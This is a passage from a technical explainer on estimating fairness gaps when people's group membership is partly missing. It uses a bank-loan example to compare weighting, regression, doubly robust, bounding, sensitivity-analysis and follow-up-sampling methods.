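In the running example, the 1,260 approved online applicants in group a are weighted by 1/0.9 and represent 1,400 people. The 105 approved branch applicants are weighted by 1/0.3 and represent 350, for a total of 1,750 approvals. The weighted refusals total 780/0.3 + 585/0.9 = 3,250, so group a's approval rate is 35%. The same calculation for group b gives 65%, which restores the 30-point gap.

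To see why this works in general, write 1(A = a) for a variable that is 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. Among people with the same X and Y,

E[O × 1(A = a) / G | X, Y] = G × m / G = m

Under ignorability, the chance of being in group a and having that recorded is G × m. Positivity ensures that we don't divide by zero. Because the representation h is fixed once X is, we can multiply both sides by h and average over everyone to get the number of approvals in group a.

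The weights depend on X and Y but not on h, so the same weights work for every model the bank might try. The uncorrected check gives the right answer for some of these models and the wrong one for others.

The correction loses little precision here. If the bank knows the recording probabilities, a 95% confidence interval for the corrected gap runs from about 27.3 to 32.7 points, which is as narrow as the interval around the uncorrected, false estimate of zero.

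In practice the bank has to estimate G, and the correction can fail if it uses the wrong model. Suppose it models recording by channel alone. The rate is the same online and at branches, so every record gets the same weight, each group's 1,365 approvals and 1,365 refusals become 2,500 of each, and the gap stays at zero. The gap also stays at zero if the bank weights by the decision alone, or uses a logistic regression with separate terms for decision and channel. Only a model that includes their interaction restores the gap. An auditor who leaves out the interaction will report a "corrected" gap of zero, with a confidence interval that looks as credible as the correct one.

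### Using the predicted probability of each group

The second method keeps G and replaces A with m. Each person counts towards each group in proportion to the chance that they belong to it. Statisticians call this a *regression estimator*.

| | All applicants | Known-group records | Share of those in group a | Estimated members of group a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved online | 2,050 | 1,845 | 68.3% | 1,400 |
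| Approved at a branch | 2,950 | 885 | 11.9% | 350 |
| Refused online | 2,950 | 885 | 88.1% | 2,600 |
| Refused at a branch | 2,050 | 1,845 | 31.7% | 650 |

Group a again has 1,750 approvals and 3,250 refusals. The bank must use the probabilities themselves, because assigning each person to the more likely group would put everyone online in group a and everyone at a branch in group b, and the gap would then be 18 points.

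This method also needs the right model for predicting group. If the bank predicts group from the decision alone, it gets 50% for everyone and a gap of zero. If it uses the channel alone, it gets a gap of 8.9 points.

In the bank's case, though, m is easier to model than G. Applying online multiplies the odds of belonging to group a by 16 among both approved and refused applicants, so a logistic regression with separate terms for account and channel describes m exactly. An auditor who omits interactions would therefore succeed with regression but not with weighting. This is luck, because in other data the recording process could be simpler to model, especially if the institution designed it.

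The regression estimator's formula doesn't contain G, so it doesn't formally need positivity. But the bank still has to learn m from applicants whose group is recorded. If its online form omitted the group question, it would have to guess m for online applicants from branch applicants.

He and colleagues suggest both weighting and prediction for hiring audits in which disclosure depends only on recorded features. They add that an auditor can use predicted group memberships to compute fairness measures without assigning anyone to a single group.

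### Needing only one of the two models

The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two methods. It starts from the prediction and then uses the known-group records to correct it. For each person, it replaces 1(A = a) with

m + (O / G) × [1(A = a) − m]

An unknown-group record has O = 0 and contributes only its prediction. A known-group record also contributes its prediction error, weighted by 1/G.

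If m is right, the prediction errors average zero among people with the same X and Y, and they still average zero when multiplied by wrong weights. If G is right, the weighted errors on the known-group records add up, on average, to the total error over everyone, so subtracting them removes the error from m.

Suppose the bank has the right G but uses m = 50% for everybody. It then predicts that 2,500 approved people are in group a. Among the 1,845 approved online applicants with a known group, it predicts 922.5 members of group a, but there are 1,260. Dividing the shortfall of 337.5 by 0.9 gives 375, which is added to the 2,500. Among the 885 at branches, it predicts 442.5, but there are 105. Dividing the excess of 337.5 by 0.3 gives 1,125, which is subtracted. The total is 2,500 + 375 − 1,125 = 1,750.

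The table gives the estimated gap, in points, for several combinations of models. The true gap is 30.

| Model of recording (G) | Model of group (m) | Weighting | Regression | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With interaction | Account and channel | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| No interaction | Account and channel | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| With interaction | Channel alone | 30 | 8.9 | 30 |
| No interaction | Channel alone | 0 | 8.9 | 26.3 |
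| No interaction | Account alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Computing all three estimates is worthwhile because if they disagree by more than sampling error, at least one model must be wrong or the sample is too small. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since in the bottom row all three give the same false zero as the uncorrected check.

Both models are wrong in the fourth row too, yet the doubly robust estimate is much better than the other two. The reason is that its error is a product. Writing Ĝ and m̂ for the estimated models, the error in the estimated share of people in group a is the average of

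(m̂ − m) × (1 − G/Ĝ)

The product is very small when both factors are small, but it can be very large when both are large. *Rescuing double robustness* (Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder, 2025) shows this with a standard benchmark, estimating an average of 210 when some values are missing. With 1,000 records and both models wrong, the root mean squared error was 1.7 for regression, 11.1 for weighting and 77.6 for the doubly robust estimator. A minority of runs with very large errors accounts for much of the 77.6, since the median error was only 5.3. But the doubly robust estimator also got worse with more data, as its root mean squared error rose from 21.9 with 200 records to 77.6 with 1,000. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 72% of the time.

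Testa and colleagues think that in applied work both models are usually wrong. They limit how far the doubly robust estimate can fall outside the range between the two simpler estimates, which reduced the error from 77.6 to 2.2. This guarantees that the result is no worse than the worse of the simpler estimates, plus some slack. The limit protects against very large errors, but it can't help when both simpler estimates are wrong in the same direction. With no slack, it would reduce the bank's 26.3 in the fourth row to 8.9.

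### From rates to the MMD

Goldstein and colleagues extend all three methods to the MMD, so that a developer can use them when h is a vector and can put the result into a training objective. The MMD consists of average similarities between pairs of people, and each average depends on both people's groups. For one person from group a and one from group b, we can write the average as

E[k(h, h′) | A = a, A′ = b] = E[k(h, h′) × 1(A = a) × 1(A′ = b)] / [P(A = a) × P(A′ = b)]

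where the prime marks the second person. The problem is now to replace the product 1(A = a) × 1(A′ = b) with something the developer can compute when one or both groups are unknown. Writing m_a and m_b for the chances of belonging to each group, the replacements are:

- Weighting (their Proposition 3): O O′ × 1(A = a) × 1(A′ = b) / (G G′)
- Regression (Proposition 4): m_a × m_b′
- Doubly robust (Proposition 5): O O′ × 1(A = a) × 1(A′ = b) / (G G′) − [(O O′ − G G′) / (G G′)] × m_a × m_b′

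The arguments are the same as before, with pairs in place of people. The two people are independent draws, so the chance that both have a known group is G × G′. In the doubly robust version, the difference between the replacement and the true product is

[(O O′ − G G′) / (G G′)] × [1(A = a) × 1(A′ = b) − m_a × m_b′]

If G is right, the first bracket averages zero for any two people's features and outcomes. If m is right, the second one does.

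Estimates based on pairs have a slightly stricter requirement than estimates of group rates. A group rate requires only one correct model for each kind of record, so G could be right for online applicants and m for branch applicants. For pairs, one of the models has to be right for everybody, because otherwise neither G × G′ nor m_a × m_b′ is right for a pair with one online and one branch applicant. If the bank's G is correct online but gives 54.6% at branches, and its m is correct at branches but gives 50% online, its doubly robust MMD is 0.153, when the true value is 0.18.

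The denominator also needs correcting, because each group's share of the known-group records may not match its share of the population. Goldstein and colleagues estimate the denominator with the one-person formulas on a quarter of each training batch and use the other three-quarters for the pairs.

A developer can fit G and m once, before training, because neither depends on h. If the sensitive attribute is a number such as age, however, the version Goldstein and colleagues derive needs three prediction models that depend on the current h, so the developer has to update them whenever h changes.

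Correcting the penalty changes the solution to the bank's training problem. The account-only rule no longer gets a penalty of zero, so a large enough λ leads to the rule that approves 69.7% of each group.

### How the corrected penalties performed

Goldstein and colleagues tested the corrected penalties in the same three experiments as the known-group penalty, with the same labels hidden. The table shows test accuracy. They report no result for weighting alone in the intensive care data.

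| Penalty | Simulation | Textured digits | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-group records only | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.17 | 0.64 ± 0.00 |
| Weighting | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.14 | – |
| Regression | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.01 |
| Doubly robust | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.00 |
| Full data | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.00 |

In the simulation, every correction roughly matched the full-data penalty. On the digits, regression and the doubly robust estimator came within two points of it, while weighting alone did barely better than no correction. On the hospital data, regression matched the full-data result, but the doubly robust penalty scored 0.62, below the 0.64 of a model with no penalty.

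The poor results on the digits seem to come mainly from the weights themselves, which make the penalty noisy, rather than from a bad model of recording. Goldstein and colleagues had hidden the labels themselves, so they knew the true recording probabilities. Weighting with those probabilities scored only 0.61. The doubly robust estimator scored 0.73 with the true probabilities and 0.72 with estimated ones.

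Small recording probabilities are one source of noise, and they matter more for pairs than for single records. In the hospital experiment, some patients kept their race label with a probability of 0.2. For two such patients, both labels are kept only 4% of the time, and the pair then gets a weight of 25. A few pairs like this can dominate a batch, so the penalty varies widely between training steps. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the 0.62 to this high variance.

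The other source is the strong link between A and Y, which is the reason for wanting invariance. This link leaves few people with some combinations of A and Y. In a batch of 1,000 from the simulation, about 500 people have Y = 0. Only about 50 of those have A = 1, and A is known for roughly 10 of them. Even with no missing labels, 50 people is not many for comparing two distributions. Goldstein and colleagues used batches of 1,500 for the digits and 4,000 for the hospital data, and they call both large.

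Regression avoids most of this trouble because it has no weights and uses every record. The doubly robust estimator brings the weights back to protect against errors in m. If m is already good, the weights mostly add noise.

To measure the noise directly, Goldstein and colleagues estimated one fixed model's MMD on 100 fresh batches of each size from 1,000 to 10,000. The largest complete batches gave a value of about 0.2, and the regression estimates stayed closer to it than the doubly robust estimates did. Unexpectedly, the doubly robust estimates varied less with estimated recording probabilities than with the true ones. A common explanation is that estimated probabilities are less extreme, but here both gave similar weights, and Goldstein and colleagues leave the difference unexplained.

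They recommend trying all three estimators and choosing among the resulting models by their validation objective. I think this advice is risky if each model is scored with its own estimate of the MMD, as in their experiments.

At the bank, a developer who left the interaction out of G would get the account-only rule, with an estimated MMD of zero and an accuracy of 70%. A developer with the right G would get the invariant rule, with the same estimated MMD but an accuracy of 66.1%. The first model would therefore score better on the validation objective and be selected. It is safer to apply all three estimators to every candidate and to distrust any model for which the estimates disagree.

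### A bound on the error of a weighted estimate

Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, work out how wrong a fairness estimate can be when it uses only complete records. Their measure is the difference between two groups in a model's average prediction error. They estimate it from the complete records, with a weight on each, and prove that with high probability

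|true gap − estimated gap| ≤ sum over both groups of (mismatch + sampling term)

The mismatch is the *total variation distance* between the group's true distribution and the distribution of its weighted complete records. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any one event. It is zero if the weights are right, and collecting more data does not reduce it if they are wrong.

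The sampling term shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of complete records in the group. It is larger for more complex prediction models and for more uneven weights. The bound measures unevenness by the average squared weight, after scaling the weights to average 1. Equal weights give the minimum of 1, and the bank's correct weights give 1.32.

The mismatch part of the argument also applies to approval rates. For the bank's unweighted known-group records, the distance over decision and channel is about 0.27 in each group, so each approval rate could be off by up to about 27 percentage points. The actual error is 15 percentage points in each group.

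The bound can be fairly loose even in good conditions. In a simulation with 50,000 people in each group and correct weights, it only narrowed the true gap to between 0 and 0.25, when the gap was about 0.13. Zhang and Long also prove a lower bound on the error, which shrinks no faster than 1/√n even with the true weights. The theorem guarantees this lower bound with a probability of only 7 in 1,440, but the average error stayed above it at every sample size they simulated.

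Their experiments with real data show how much the choice of weights matters. They deleted values from records of criminal defendants in Florida and estimated the gap in prediction error between men and women. When missingness depended only on recorded features, the average error of the estimate was 1.52 points without weights, 1.14 with the true weights and 1.24 with weights from a correctly specified logistic regression. Weights from a support vector machine, a more flexible method, gave an error of 46.5 points. When missingness depended on the missing values themselves, the logistic weights reduced the error only from 5.32 points to 5.11.

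On gene expression data from 649 patients, even weighting with the correctly specified logistic regression did worse than no weighting. The training set had 500 patients and 1,000 features, which was probably too little data to estimate the probabilities well.

The weights depend on the probability that a record is complete, but the training labels show only whether it is complete. A flexible method that predicts these labels well therefore tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1. If the bank's auditor uses a simple logistic regression, it will miss the interaction, but a method flexible enough to find it may produce extreme weights.

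Zhang and Long assume that everyone's group is known and that features or outcomes are missing, so their model of recording can use A as an input. The bank's model can't, because A is missing exactly where O = 0, and the bank has to rely on ignorability to justify leaving A out. But the bank can use regression because it has everyone's features and decisions, whereas Zhang and Long consider only methods that discard incomplete records.

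### Newer estimators and tests

Papers from 2025 and 2026 develop similar tools, mostly for related problems. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2025) derives a doubly robust estimator, with confidence intervals, for a version of demographic parity. One of the estimator's two models predicts the group from the features, much like m, and the estimator's error is again a product of the two models' errors. But the estimator needs every person's group, and it measures whether the data would lead an accurate model to treat groups differently, not whether a particular model does.

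In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) audit a particular model. They use the model's score and other data to predict missing outcomes, such as diagnoses that a doctor must read from a medical file. In two medical audits, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half. They assume that the group is always known and that outcomes are missing completely at random. The second assumption is reasonable when the auditor chooses at random which files to read. A bank could similarly make group labels missing completely at random by picking applicants at random and making a serious effort to learn their group.

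To certify a model, the auditor needs a test or a confidence limit as well as an estimate. Cuparić, Milošević and Radojevic (2026), in *Testing independence in the presence of missing data*, prove that their independence test is valid when values are missing completely at random, but in that case the known-group check needs no correction.

In *PAIR-CI*, Robinson and Lall (2026) study tests that fill in missing values and then treat the data as complete. If errors in the filled-in values create a false association, such a test will almost certainly reject a true independence in a large enough sample. In simulations with non-ignorable missingness, existing tests of this type had false alarm rates of 28% to 45%, although the intended rate was 5%. The proposed test compares two prediction models, one with the variable of interest and one with a scrambled copy of it. Both models use the same filled-in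 data, so the errors in the filled-in values largely cancel. The test's overall false alarm rate was at most 3.6%.

The theory behind that test covers gaps in the variables that the auditor holds fixed, but the bank's gaps are in A. For gaps in the tested variables, Robinson and Lall report simulated false alarm rates between 0% and 6.8%. These rates suggest that the test rarely flags an invariant model, but they don't measure how often it misses a real dependence, which an auditor needs to know before issuing a certificate.

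Two recent kernel methods come closer to a corrected MMD test. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) gives a doubly robust estimator for an MMD between conditional distributions, which converges to the true value if the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) fits its two models on one part of the data, splits the rest in half, and compares the estimates from the two halves. When there is no difference, the resulting statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a threshold is easy to set. Both methods would still need adapting to missing group labels, and a certificate would also require reversing the burden of proof, as Liu and Gandy's tests do.

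All the corrections for missing groups described here depend on ignorability. If the bank never stored the channel, it could weight only by the decision, and the corrected gap would be zero. *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (Zeng, Adams and Bodenham, 2024) avoids any assumption about why data are missing by bounding the MMD statistic over all the values the missing data could take. Its test typically has good power when 5% to 10% of the data are missing, but the bank is missing the group for 45% of its applicants.

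## What can be concluded when missingness depends on the group itself?

If people with identical records answer at different rates depending on their group, the records can only narrow the population gap to a range. To narrow it further, an auditor has to add outside knowledge or collect some of the missing answers. The bank is in this position if it never stored the application channel. Its records then contain every applicant's decision, but the group for only 54.6% of them.

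### Why the records cannot show whether missingness is ignorable

Among approved applicants, the bank knows of 1,365 in group a and 1,365 in group b, and has 2,270 whose group is unknown. The counts for refused applicants are the same. Two explanations predict exactly these counts. In the first, everyone answers 54.6% of the time, whatever their group, so the missingness is ignorable, the unknown-group records split evenly, and the model has no gap. In the second, which is the true one, approved applicants answer 78% of the time in group a and 42% in group b, refused applicants answer 42% of the time in group a and 78% in group b, and the gap is 30 points. No test on these records can favour one explanation over the other, however many applicants there are.

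Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that the same thing happens with any incomplete dataset. They start from a fitted non-ignorable model and change only its predictions for the missing values, keeping everything it implies about the recorded ones. At the bank, that means giving unknown-group applicants the same mix of groups as known-group applicants with the same decision. The result is an ignorable model that fits the recorded data equally well.

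Data can contradict some stricter assumptions. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives examples with two incomplete yes-or-no variables, where the recorded data have eight free numbers but the model has only seven. The bank's records have one incomplete variable and five free numbers. The ignorable model also has five (the approval rate, plus a group mix and a recording rate for each decision), so it fits any counts.

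Reweighting may fail for the same reason. The correct weights count each known approved applicant as 1/0.78 people in group a and 1/0.42 in group b. But the bank knows only that the weighted approvals must add up to 5,000, and swapping the two rates also gives that total while reversing the gap.

Comparing several estimators doesn't help here, although it can expose a badly fitted model. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) notes that all estimators that assume ignorability, and add no restriction that conflicts with it, converge to the same value whether or not the assumption is true. If the bank had only the decision to work from, it would get zero from all of them.

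Researchers disagree about how often ignorability is a reasonable assumption. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Molenberghs and colleagues are more favourable, partly because of a survey taken a month before Slovenia's 1990s independence vote. They wanted to estimate the share of people who would both turn out and vote yes, but many respondents answered "don't know". Ignorable models from an earlier study estimated 88.3% or 89.2%, and a non-ignorable one estimated 78.2%. The actual result was 88.5%.

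That gives some support to ignorability as a starting assumption, but only the vote itself showed that the assumption had worked, and auditors rarely have such a check. Dropping everyone with an incomplete answer gave 92.8%, which was too high even if every undecided person was a yes, because it left out people whose one recorded answer already ruled them out as yes voters.

### Worst-case bounds

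An auditor who doesn't want to assume anything about the missing answers can calculate every gap that they allow. Economists call this *partial identification*. The share of all applicants who are approved and belong to group a is

P(h = 1, A = a) = P(h = 1, A = a, O = 1) + P(h = 1, O = 0) × P(A = a | h = 1, O = 0)

The records supply everything except the last factor, which can be anything from 0 to 1. At the bank, the share is therefore between 13.65% and 36.35%. A similar equation holds for refused applicants.

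The gap in favour of group b is largest if all 2,270 approved unknown-group applicants belong to group b and all 2,270 refused ones belong to group a. Group a then has 1,365 approvals among 5,000 people, or 27.3%, and group b has 3,635 among 5,000, or 72.7%, a gap of 45.4 points. The opposite assignment gives the same gap in favour of group a. Moving people between the groups one at a time gives the values in between, so a gap of zero among applicants whose group is known is compatible with any overall gap from −45.4 to +45.4 points.

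More applicants would not narrow this range, because more answers would be missing too. When the known-group records are as evenly balanced as the bank's, the bounds are plus and minus the share of records without a group. The bank could use them to certify a gap below 5 points only if it knew the group of more than 95% of its applicants.

Manski recounts that the statistician Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but later thought the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. Manski replies that researchers can see from a wide range how much of a precise answer would come from their assumptions. Assuming more makes a conclusion more precise but less believable, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

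### Narrowing the bounds with outside knowledge

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one shrinks the bounds. The table does this for the bank, with each row adding one assumption to the records. Positive numbers mean that group b is ahead.

| Added assumption | Possible gap, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −45.4 to 45.4 |
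| Each group makes up half of all applicants | −45.4 to 45.4 |
| Compared with known-group applicants who got the same decision, unknown-group ones are no less often in group b if approved, and no less often in group a if refused | 0 to 45.4 |
| Group a makes up 80% of online applicants and 20% of branch applicants | 24.8 to 41.2 |
| At most a tenth of the missing answers are missing for reasons related to the group, and the rest resemble the known answers for the same decision | −4.5 to 4.5 |
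| Missingness is ignorable given the decision | 0 |

The true gap is 30 points, so the last two rows, which give the most precise answers, are wrong.

Overall population shares don't narrow the bounds here, because both extreme assignments put 5,000 people in each group. Knowing each group's share within each channel narrows them a great deal, if the bank stores the channel. If 4,000 online applicants belong to group a and the bank knows 2,040 of them, the other 1,960 must be among the online applicants whose group is unknown. Only 205 online applicants of unknown group were approved, so most of the 1,960 must have been refused. At branches, the same reasoning leaves 310 unknown members of group a. Only 205 branch applicants of unknown group were refused, so at least 105 of the 310 must have been approved. Group a's approval rate is therefore between 29.4% and 37.6%. This proves, without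 any assumption about why people didn't answer, that the model is not invariant.

But the shares have to describe the bank's own applicants. If an auditor took them from a regional survey in which group a was 70% online and 30% at branches, the bounds would be 4.8 to 21.2 points and would not contain the true gap.

Knowing why answers are missing also helps. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which studies HIV in Malawi, separates people who refused a test from those whose results were missing because of careless data collection or because they had moved house. It assumes that carelessness and moving are unrelated to HIV status, so only the refusals need worst-case assumptions. An institution may not know why each answer is missing. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024) develop bounds for that situation in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of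 informative and non-informative missingness*, and the "at most a tenth" row follows the same idea.

Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023) study two other kinds of restriction. One restricts the direction of the bias, as in the third row of the table. The other uses an *instrumental variable*, here something that affects whether people answer but is otherwise unrelated to their group and decision. The bank could create one by randomly giving applicants different versions of the question. Apart from chance differences, the true gap is the same for every version, so it must lie where the bounds from all the versions overlap.

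### Bounds from two separate datasets

Some institutions have no group data at all, but outside statistics can still limit the gap. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, combine a dataset of decisions with another that gives group shares. The two must have some feature in common, such as location. Among people with the same value of that feature,

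max(0, P(h = 1) + P(A = a) − 1) ≤ P(h = 1, A = a) ≤ min(P(h = 1), P(A = a))

Suppose the bank had decisions, channels and the group shares for each channel, but no individual answers. Online, 41% of applicants are approved and 80% belong to group a, so between 21% and 41% of online applicants must be approved members of group a. At branches, the range is 0% to 20%. The gap could then be from −22 to 58 points. Neither this range nor the one from the known-group records excludes zero, but combining the two sources does.

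Kallus and colleagues tried this on 14,903 US mortgage applications, hiding each applicant's race and using county, income or both as the shared feature. The bounds contained the true gaps in approval rates, but they also contained zero, so they couldn't show whether any gap existed. The method worked better for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, because genetic variants are closely related to both race and the right dose. There, the bounds showed that the algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose than other patients who did.

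Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, use a search instead of a formula. In their main example, a bank knows applicants' savings and occupations, and a census gives the ethnic mix of each occupation. If all three variables are binary, they form eight combinations, and the two datasets determine all but two of the numbers needed to describe how common each combination is. The method tries 100 values for each of those two numbers, giving up to 10,000 possible populations, and calculates the model's fairness in every one.

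They tested it on 25,000 simulated cases, including many where the two datasets disagreed about the shared variable. The bounds always contained the true gap in approval rates, but they were 57 percentage points wide on average. Their width may explain why they held even when the datasets disagreed, whereas wrong shares invalidated the bank's much narrower bounds.

Ramineni and colleagues also suggest estimating with the average over all the possible populations. The error of this estimate averaged only −0.2 points because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out across cases, but its standard deviation was 15 points. An auditor has only one case, and an error of 15 points is far too large if the tolerance is 5.

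Their bounds were more useful on census data about income. Every possible ratio between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, so the model failed the four-fifths rule whatever the missing information was. The experiments with bounds used only three binary variables, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Sensitivity analysis

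Worst-case bounds give an implausible pattern of answers the same weight as a likely one. A *sensitivity analysis* instead calculates how strongly recording would have to depend on both the group and the decision for a gap of a given size to stay hidden. The auditor can then judge whether a dependence that strong is plausible.

The selection odds ratio gives a simple way to do this. Suppose that the groups are equally large, half of all applicants are approved, and the known-group records show no gap. If the true gap is d in favour of group b, the approval rates must be (1 − d)/2 in group a and (1 + d)/2 in group b. The odds of approval are (1 − d)/(1 + d) in group a and the inverse in group b, so the true odds ratio is

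((1 − d)/(1 + d))²

Multiplying this by the selection odds ratio gives the known-group odds ratio, which is 1. Therefore

selection odds ratio = ((1 + d)/(1 − d))²

The table applies the formula to the bank and adds the recording rates that each gap would require.

| Hidden gap | Selection odds ratio | Recording rate: approved in a, refused in b | Recording rate: refused in a, approved in b |
|---|---|---|---|
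| 0 points | 1 | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| 5 points | 1.22 | 57.5% | 52.0% |
| 10 points | 1.49 | 60.7% | 49.6% |
| 30 points | 3.45 | 78.0% | 42.0% |
| 45.4 points | 7.09 | 100% | 37.6% |

The bottom row is the worst-case bound, where one of the rates reaches 100% and can go no higher.

A 5-point gap requires recording rates to differ by only 5.5 points. To certify that the gap is smaller than 5 points, an auditor would have to argue that the selection odds ratio is below 1.22, and nothing in the records supports such a precise claim. A 30-point gap requires one set of people to answer almost twice as often as the other. Someone who didn't know about the bank's forms might reasonably doubt that difference.

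Epidemiologists have similar methods for studies that cover only part of a population. Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, limit how far selection can distort the ratio of two groups' rates. Their main result assumes that some factor U accounts for the selection, so that among people with the same group and the same U, the outcome is unrelated to being in the study. In each group, the researcher chooses two numbers. One, r, is the largest ratio between the outcome rates of people with different values of U. The other, s, measures how much more common some value of U is among selected people than among the rest (or the reverse, in the comparison group). The distortion is then at most

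[r₁s₁ / (r₁ + s₁ − 1)] × [r₀s₀ / (r₀ + s₀ − 1)]

They apply this to a study in Brazil that found the odds of microcephaly, an abnormally small head, were 73 times as high in babies exposed to the Zika virus before birth. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. With plausible values for the effect of access to medical care, this could have inflated the odds ratio by a factor of at most 1.51, which would still leave an odds ratio of at least 48. To explain away the whole association, all four numbers would have to be about 16.6, or some would have to be higher if others were lower.

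An audit that finds no gap has no such margin. By the same formula, a true ratio of 0.8 between two groups' approval rates could look like equality if all four numbers were only about 1.5. Sensitivity analysis is therefore better at supporting a finding of a large disparity than a finding of no disparity.

At the bank, U would be how the bank asked the question, either conveniently, with a 90% response rate, or inconveniently, with a 30% rate. The formula then allows a distortion of up to 6.0, while the actual distortion is 1.86. This bound is even looser than the worst-case bounds because the formula ignores the decisions of people whose group is unknown. *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* shows that Smith and VanderWeele's bounds are the tightest possible only under certain conditions, and derives tighter ones that also use the probability of selection.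 *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* gives a method that searches over models of who gets selected and discards those that conflict with known response rates or population averages.

Fawkes and colleagues built a general tool for fairness audits. The auditor draws a causal graph of the suspected bias and limits its strength, and the software finds the largest and smallest values the fairness measure could take. They tested a model trained for equalized odds on census data, allowing for up to 5% of people to be missing from the data and up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong. The upper bound on the equalized odds gap reached the largest possible value. Demographic parity was less sensitive to such biases across their 14 datasets. They advise starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that an analyst can see which later assumptions produce the result.

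### Following up a random sample

The most direct solution is for the auditor to choose some of the unknown-group records at random and find out those people's groups. Statisticians call this *double sampling*. Unlike the people who answered the original question, the people in this sample did not select themselves.

Suppose the bank randomly picks 400 of its 4,540 unknown-group applicants and learns each one's group. It should find about 200 people from each group, with approval rates of about 17% in group a and 83% in group b. The known-group records, which cover 54.6% of each group, show no approval gap, and the other 45.4% have a gap of about 66 points. The estimated gap across all applicants is 0.546 × 0 + 0.454 × 66 = 30 points, give or take about 4.

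The follow-up also lets the bank test ignorability. Half of the approved applicants whose group was already known belong to group a, but only about 17% of the approved applicants in the follow-up do, so missingness can't be ignorable given the decision alone. If the bank had stored the channel, it could compare people within each channel as well, and would find the same group mix in the original and new answers, apart from sampling error.

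Some people will refuse the follow-up too. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) applies worst-case bounds to whatever is still missing after it. If a fifth of the bank's 400 refuse and the rest show the same 17% and 83%, the true gap is between 14.9 and 33.1 points, before allowing for sampling error, which is still enough to reject the model. If 40% refuse, the range includes zero again. A small follow-up in which nearly everyone answers can therefore be more informative than a large one in which many refuse.

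Repeating the original request is unlikely to achieve this. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), which concerns medical records, warns that the method is hardest to justify when researchers contact people in the same way both times. People who ignored the bank's emailed survey may well ignore a second one, so a phone call would be better. The sample must also cover every kind of person whose group is missing, but the bank can sample some kinds of applicant more heavily than others as long as it sets the probabilities itself and corrects for them.

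A follow-up doesn't always need the person's participation. *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) discusses weight-loss surgery patients, who may be more likely to have complete records if the surgery failed, because they keep going back for care. Researchers can phone the patients with incomplete records or read their medical charts. A bank might similarly find an applicant's group in an older file.

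Each follow-up answer costs more to get than one on a form, so the size of the follow-up sample matters. *Stop or Continue Data Collection* (2015) describes how a survey agency can choose it. The agency fills in plausible answers for everyone who hasn't responded, treats them as true, and draws simulated follow-up samples of different sizes to see how much accuracy each would add. The plausible answers depend on assumptions about the missing data, but the agency uses them only to choose the sample size and bases the final estimate on real answers.

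Consent is harder to deal with, because some people left the question blank on purpose. A follow-up should explain why the bank is asking and let people refuse again. Looking up their group in another file would avoid refusals but override the choice of anyone who had declined. Calling people whom a loan officer never asked is less of a problem. Kallus and colleagues point out that US lenders aren't allowed to collect race or ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans. This rules out a follow-up too.

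## Does inferring the missing attribute solve the problem?

Inferring people's groups gives the correct gap between groups in the population only under assumptions that the inferred data cannot confirm. It is still the usual approach where the law bars lenders from asking people which group they belong to. Studies that compared inferred race with better data found both overestimates and underestimates of the gap, and one common method underestimated a true gap by more than half.

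### Where the guesses come from

*Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG) predicts race from a person's surname and address. For each race, it uses US census data to find the share of people with that surname who are of that race, and the share of that race's members who live in that area. It multiplies these two figures for each race, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its neighbourhood rate gives a ratio of 1.2 to 0.7, so a resident with that surname has a 63% chance of being Black. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), someone with the surname Diaz in ZIP code 90403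 has an 81% chance of being Hispanic.

The multiplication assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other or when a racial category is broad. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Asian American called Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Few countries have the tables this method needs, so *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version based on lists of names for each group.

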